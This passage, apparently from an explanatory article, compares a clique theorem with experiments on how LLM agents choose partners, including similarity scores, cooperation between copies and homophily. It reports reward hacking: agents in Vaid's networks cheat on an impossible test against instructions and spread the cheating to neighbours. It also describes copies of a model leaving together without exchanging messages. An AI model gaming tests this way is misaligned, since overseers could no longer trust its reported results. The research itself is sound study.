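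The similarity measured between model families may be too high for agents to sort into separate cliques. Kundu and colleagues compared five models from four developers on four sets of questions, about personality, moral dilemmas, decision theory and expert knowledge. They calculated most scores from how often two models gave the same answer, and also asked models to judge how similar they were from their answers and reasoning. The scores ranged from 62% to 99%, except those calculated from answers to the expert questions. With b above 0.6 for every pair, agents who followed the similarity equilibrium would keep every channel and form a single clique.

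The choice of questions can therefore affect whether channels are kept. When the models played with calculated scores, their average payoff was 1.73 with scores from the moral dilemmas and 1.02 with scores from the expert questions. At a channel cost of 1.5, the average channel would be worth keeping with the moral dilemma scores but not with the expert question scores.

Agents may also act on meaningless scores. In one test, the instructions said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how an agent decides. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at higher scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A developer or another agent could thus create or remove links by announcing a number. Wording also affected cooperation. When the instructions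 described how different the agents were, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%, and Claude never cooperated.

### Copies that leave together

Similarity can also affect links between agents who don't play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Return to the complete network with B agents at 2, where each A agent gets 111.1. A1 is considering whether to close its channels to both B agents. Its payoff after efforts adjust depends on how many of the other A agents do the same:

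| Other A agents who also leave | A1's payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 83.1 |
| One | 92.0 |
| Both | 121.5 |

If A1 treats the others' decisions as independent of its own and expects them to stay, it stays too. Now suppose that A1 expects each of the others to leave with probability b if it leaves itself. Kundu and colleagues show that the similarity equilibrium can be read in just this way, as a move by a random group in which each other agent joins with probability b. A1's expected payoff from leaving is

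83.1(1 − b)² + 92.0 × 2b(1 − b) + 121.5b².

This exceeds 111.1 when b is above about 0.81. Three copies of a model that reason evidentially could therefore leave the B agents without exchanging a message, although pairwise stability predicts that the complete network will last.

Similarity matters less for the opposite move. Suppose the B agents work at 4 alone and the population starts in two cliques. If A1 opens channels to both B agents, it gets 134.4 once efforts adjust, even if A2 and A3 don't follow, so foresight about effort is enough to make the move worthwhile.

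### Shared reasoning and shared identity

Two agents can reason alike without being the same model, and either similarity may matter to an agent choosing partners. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an extreme case, CliqueBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It refuses to cooperate with a program that behaves identically if the code is formatted differently. Other programs can cooperate safely by proving facts about each other's behaviour, without checking whether they are copies. A network of these programs would sort by behaviour rather than by identity, as a network of CliqueBots would.

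Earlier experiments with LLM agents changed only the stated identity of the other player. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing a repeated public goods game against themselves, and this changed how much they contributed. The result leaves open whether the models responded to the name or to what it implied about the other player's reasoning.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) used more than 200,000 decisions by seven models to separate the effect of identity from that of expected correlation between decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves, so cooperation depended on the expected correlation, not on identity.

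This seems to conflict with the finding by Del Giudice and colleagues that visible family labels alone can split a group. But agents in that experiment had no information about how the others reasoned, so they may have used the labels to guess this, rather than simply favouring their own label. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could show agents both a family label and a reliable record of how often each potential partner had made the same decision as they had. If agents still preferred partners with their own label when the records were equally good, shared reasoning could not explain that preference.

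Agents may not need labels or scores to recognize a similar partner. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, studied agents that inferred similarity for themselves. Those that planned optimally consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to each agent's uncertainty about its own future decisions, which it learns about in the same way as it learns about others'. Its decision to cooperate is then evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. Similar agents could therefore find one another even if a developer hid every model name.

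Whether they would then sort by family depends on how similarly a family's models make the decisions that matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven providers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's models all cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. An agent that chose partners by how similarly they decide would have reason to group the Anthropic models together, but much less reason to group the Google ones.

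## Comparing the prediction with networks that AI agents have formed

Since 2024, several research teams have let LLM agents choose their own contacts and recorded the resulting networks. To compare these networks with the theorem, we first need to know how sorting into cliques by training would appear in a record of who contacted whom.

### What to look for in a log of interactions

Suppose the six auditing agents have worked together for a week, and a log contains every channel request, reply, message and closure. A1 and B1 have a link in the theorem's sense only if both agreed to a channel and have kept it open despite chances to close it, so a message from A1 to B1 is not enough.

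Refused requests matter as much as accepted ones because they help explain why a link is missing. The final network can look the same whether careful agents turn away careless ones, as the theorem predicts for the audit, or each family favours its own members. In the first case, the careless family sends requests and the careful family refuses them. In the second, both families refuse each other's requests, or neither sends any.

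To check for closed groups, an analyst can use the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of an agent's partners that are linked to each other. It is 1 for every agent in two separate triangles, and 0 for a coordinator whose three assistants aren't linked to one another. But the coefficient also rises when agents introduce their partners to one another, so the analyst must also count the links between groups.

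The groups should also differ in behaviour. If a link with agent j is worth 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ to agent i, two agents without a link must differ in effort by at least 3, because otherwise both would gain by linking. If all six agents make about the same effort and still divide into two groups, the theorem does not explain the division.

Finally, the groups should match the model families more closely than they would by chance. Six agents can divide into two groups of three in ten ways, so a random division of this kind has a 1 in 10 chance of exactly matching two families of three. With six agents per family, the chance falls to 1 in 462. An exact match in a single run with six agents is therefore weak evidence, but two independent runs would both match by chance only 1 time in 100.

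### Telling selection from influence

Linked agents may be alike because similar agents chose each other (selection) or because they became alike after linking (influence). The theorem allows for both, but the groups in Proposition 3 depend on how agents behave before they have any links.

Measurements at several times can separate selection from influence. Suppose two agents picked at random differ in effort by 4 on average, pairs that are about to link differ by 3, and ten rounds later those same pairs differ by 1. If unlinked pairs still differ by 4, selection accounts for the first drop of 1 and influence for the further drop of 2. If the average difference within unlinked pairs has also fallen by 2, the later drop probably comes from something that affects all agents, such as a change in instructions.

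The analyst must also keep tracking pairs after they separate. Suppose ten pairs are linked, five with an effort gap of 1 and five with a gap of 5, so the average gap is 3. If the five dissimilar pairs then cut their links, the average gap among the remaining linked pairs falls to 1, although no agent has changed its effort.

An experimenter can isolate influence by assigning the links. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. In each of five rounds, every agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code.

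In networks where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agent had chosen its neighbours, so the cheaters had not sought one another out, though someone who saw only a snapshot might conclude that they had.

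These two percentages do not measure exactly how strongly agents influence each other, because Vaid did not randomise which agents had a cheating neighbour. Smaller tests, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, give better evidence. Seeing one accepted cheat by a teammate raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated to 86%, compared with 9% otherwise. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the share was 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and never copied it.

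How easily agents influence one another therefore depends on the model. Suppose an experimenter linked GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 agents at random and showed all of them a cheat that had been accepted. If they behaved as in these tests, most of the GPT-4.1 agents would cheat and none of the Claude agents would, so behaviour would match training even though the links were random.

Influence can also change what looks like an agent's type. In one of Vaid's tests, agents went on to a second problem within the same conversation. They cheated on it 70% of the time if they had met an accepted cheat during the first problem, and 32% of the time if they had seen no earlier work by teammates. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, however, no agent cheated on a second problem. To measure type as the theorem defines it, researchers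 should test agents before they have any contact with others.

Closed groups may slow such influence a little. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, and 34% in networks with random links, though Vaid's design had little power to detect a difference.

Outside experiments, selection and influence usually occur together. In 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests organised themselves into a hierarchy, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, but there was no second model family to compare them with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents that joined were probably already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them more open to one another's influence.

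### Sorting when every agent runs on the same model

If every agent in a network runs on the same model, differences in training cannot cause any sorting. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew networks of this kind, each using one of four models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 4 Scout. Each network began with four members, all linked to one another, and new members then joined one at a time. In the main runs, each newcomer saw a random list of up to 50 existing members and had to choose exactly three contacts from it.

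The list gave each member's number of links and, in most runs, one social trait such as gender, age or political orientation. When it gave only the number of links, newcomers usually chose the members with the most links, which produced hubs. When it also gave a trait, newcomers favoured members who shared it. Across more than a million choices, political orientation had the strongest effect, and gender and education had the weakest.

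Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured sorting with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 when links don't depend on a trait and 1 when every link joins agents who share it. The coefficient was close to 1 for almost every trait in networks of GPT-4o mini agents. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents sorted least on average, but they still sorted strongly by political orientation.

This is strong homophily, but the rules prevented large cliques. The last member to join a clique must have chosen all the others on arrival, and it could choose only three, so no clique can have more than four members. A finished network of 350 members has 1,044 links, while two separate cliques of 175 would need 30,450.

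The experiment also left out the incentives in the theorem. Links brought no payoff, existing members could not refuse newcomers, and nobody could drop a link. The newcomers had little information besides the trait and the number of links. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that, when the list gave only numbers of links, the models may have used them because they had no other information.

Agents could form links without the other agent's consent, which may have hidden some separation. Agents labelled male chose female contacts, and agents without a college degree chose graduates, more often than the reverse. If the more popular group had been able to refuse, some of these links would not have formed. Likewise, in the theorem's audit case, careless agents want careful partners who refuse them, so a network where links need no consent would show less sorting than the theorem predicts.

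Papachristou and Yuan had already reported hubs and homophily among LLM agents in 2024, using agents with no memory of earlier interactions.

Agents do not always prefer similar partners. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked a host agent to choose one of six candidates as its partner for a task, such as inventing a product or finding the cause of a software fault. A short description presented each candidate as open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable, neurotic or balanced. Every host and candidate ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers told the hosts that the candidates were equally capable.

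In 150 trials the host had no assigned personality. In another 225 it had one of the first five, so it could always choose a candidate like itself. It did so in 25 of those trials (11.1%), compared with 16.7% expected from random choice.

But hosts without a personality also favoured certain candidates, the conscientious one for most tasks and the open one for creative work. If hosts with a personality had chosen in the same way, they would have picked a candidate with their own personality 20% of the time. The table compares the two groups of hosts.

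| Candidate's personality | Chosen by hosts without a personality | Chosen by hosts with the same personality |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | 28.9% |
| Open | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |

Conscientious hosts account for most of the difference. At the rate in the middle column, they would have chosen a conscientious partner about 31 times in 45 trials, but they did so only 13 times. Extraverted and agreeable hosts never chose partners who shared their trait, but hosts without a personality never chose extraverted or agreeable partners either, so this is not evidence that they avoided similar partners.

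The conscientious hosts mostly chose a neurotic partner to look for errors or an open one to supply ideas. They seem to have wanted a partner with strengths they lacked, like the theorists and empiricists in the research networks described earlier. In the clique theorem, by contrast, all agents rank potential partners in the same order. The experiment also could not have produced cliques, because only the hosts chose and their choices created no lasting links.

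### A social network of 32,000 agents

Some agents have chosen contacts over a much longer period. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyses seven million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X whose users are all LLM agents. The data run from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents started with a backstory that gave them a character, and each had a memory of its past posts and actions. Agents repeatedly chose what to do next from a list that included posting, replying, following and unfollowing.

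Hashemi and Macy compared agents by the meaning of their posts. On average, an agent was 1.91 times as similar to the agents it followed as to those it did not. This is a ratio of similarity scores, not of the likelihood of following. They also describe the similarity as already present when the agents connected, which points to selection.

The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold over a year, both with and without backstories. Hashemi and Macy regard this as consistent with influence, but call their study descriptive rather than causal. Agents could unfollow one another, so some of the rise may come from dissimilar pairs separating. All the agents' writing may also have drifted in the same direction, since their posts became easier for a program that detects AI-generated text to recognise.

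The agents sorted by politics less strongly than people do. Hashemi and Macy identified 1,678 agents whose political posts leaned liberal and 310 whose posts leaned conservative. The assortativity coefficient for links among them was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. Agents who had posted toxic messages also sorted less than people do, with a coefficient of 0.064 compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks.

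Another measure makes the political division look much sharper, since links between liberal and conservative agents were only 0.34 times as common as expected. The two figures are consistent if liberal agents, who made up 84% of the agents, held about 95% of all link ends. Links between the groups would then be rare mainly because conservative agents had few links of any kind. This is another reason to account for each group's number of links before inferring a preference.

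Of the follow links, 42.8% went both ways. If we keep only pairs who followed each other, 23,616 agents and 223,713 links remain, or about 19 partners per agent. These mutual follows are the closest thing on the platform to the theorem's links, although agents could follow each other without consent.

The mutual network is neither a set of separate cliques nor a nested split graph. The shortest route between two agents had 3.44 links on average. In separate cliques, any two agents that can reach each other are directly linked. In a nested split graph, they are at most two links apart, because the most connected agent is linked to every other agent that has any links. A single long chain of overlapping cliques would fit even less well, because if each agent were linked to the 19 or so agents nearest to it in a ranking, the average route would have about 800 links.

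The network therefore shows homophily but not the structure the theorem predicts. Similarity here also meant writing about similar things, not having similar training. Two agents running on the same model would count as dissimilar if one posted about cats and the other about finance.

### Networks that mix models

Testing whether similar training leads agents to form cliques requires networks whose agents run on different models. In the experiment by Del Giudice and colleagues, communities followed the agents' visible labels more closely than their true model families. A study of agents choosing collaborators found instead that some models became more prominent than others.

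Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, started each network with four unlinked agents, two of each type. A type could be a model or a role, such as explaining answers or checking them. Over 100 steps, a program added agents and chose which ones should approach others. Their abstract describes 100 agents, but with the default settings only about half the steps add an agent, which would give a total of about 54.

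In the question-answering task, each agent held one of five pieces of evidence. The program selected an agent to write a paragraph persuading another to work with it. The second agent could refuse, or accept and decide how many tokens, how many rounds of conversation and how much reasoning to devote to the exchange. Each could see the other's model and role.

In each pair of models from the same developer, the stronger one generally became more prominent: GPT-4.1 over GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash over Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B over Llama 3.1 8B. In three comparisons between developers, the proprietary model generally outranked the one with openly available weights: GPT over Llama, Gemini over Qwen, and Grok over Mistral.

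Agents' roles affected their prominence even when every agent ran on the same model. Agents told to explain answers became more prominent than those told to verify them, and agents arguing for a position became more prominent than those arguing against it. These differences persisted when Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the less prominent role a stronger model. An agent's instructions could therefore affect its prominence more than its training did.

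Zhang and Krishnamurthy do not report how often agents linked within and between types, but their measure of prominence shows that the types did not form separate groups. They divide the communication that a type sends by the communication it receives. If agents communicated only within their own type, each type would receive exactly what it sent, and both ratios would be 1. Suppose instead that 100 units of communication divide as follows:

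| | Received by type R | Received by type B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by type R | 30 | 30 |
| Sent by type B | 10 | 30 |

Type R sends 60 units and receives 40, for a ratio of 1.5, while type B sends 40 and receives 60, for a ratio of about 0.67. In the experiments, the ratios also differed between types, so more communication must have crossed between them in one direction than in the other.

In these networks, a few agents had many links and many agents had few. This resembles a nested split graph, but a network can have such hubs without its agents' sets of partners being nested.

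The rules of the experiment also helped to create hubs. The more communication a type had received, the more often the program selected its members for others to approach. For example, suppose that after 100 steps each type has 27 agents, but one type has received 70% of the communication. With the default settings, the program would select that type about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored past communication.

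Agents could refuse an approach, but they did not choose whom to approach and could not close a link later, so their consent was only partial. The program also scaled the tokens granted in each step to the same total, so three small grants could add as much communication as three large ones. The clique cases require agents to become choosier as they work harder, but the instructions attached no penalty to granting tokens, so a careful agent had little reason to do so.

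Some models may have been prominent partly because of their reputations, since agents saw model names. The instructions told agents to judge how reliable a potential partner was, and a name such as GPT or Llama could affect this judgement regardless of what the partner wrote. Hiding the names would show whether the pattern depended on them.

Which agents became hubs affected what information spread. Zhang and Krishnamurthy held the finished networks fixed and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds on 50 questions. Correct answers became more common when the hubs were the more reliable agents. Otherwise, false claims became more common.

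Agents can also form groups in which everyone works together. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents divide themselves into teams to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. In each round, agents said whether they wanted to stay in their team or move, and at most one moved. Because an agent could belong to only one team, the rules guaranteed separate groups, which is one feature of the clique prediction, and left open only who would join whom.

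A division counted as stable if no agent said it would rather join another team or work alone. When instructions led the agents through a comparison of skills and coordination costs, 73.2% of 400 runs ended in a stable division. The figure was 58.4% with general instructions to reason step by step and 41.8% when agents simply stated a preference.

This test differs from pairwise stability because a team could not refuse a new member. In the earlier population of two careless agents working at 4 and three careful ones working at 9, the two separate cliques are pairwise stable. But a careless agent that could join the careful clique without permission would gain 28 from each of three new links and lose only the 8 from its present link. The division would therefore fail Guo and colleagues' test.

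Their results also describe what agents said they preferred, not what would have been best for them under the paper's payoff formula. The formula takes the team's best score for each of three skills, averages these scores, subtracts a coordination cost that rises with team size, and divides the result equally among the members. With the published skill scores, every agent would get at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.19 in any team, so the only stable division is six agents working separately.

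Mixing models nevertheless improved accuracy, which was 81% when the six agents came from three families, compared with 76% for GPT-4 agents alone, 74% for Claude agents and 68% for Llama agents. Divisions were stable 81.2% of the time among Claude agents, 73.2% in the mixed population and 62.3% among Llama agents.

Guo and colleagues do not report which models chose to work together, so we cannot tell from their results whether the agents sorted by family. If the agents had formed three pairs at random, only one run in 15 would have matched every agent with another on the same model. Repeated runs could therefore have revealed even a moderate tendency to sort by family.
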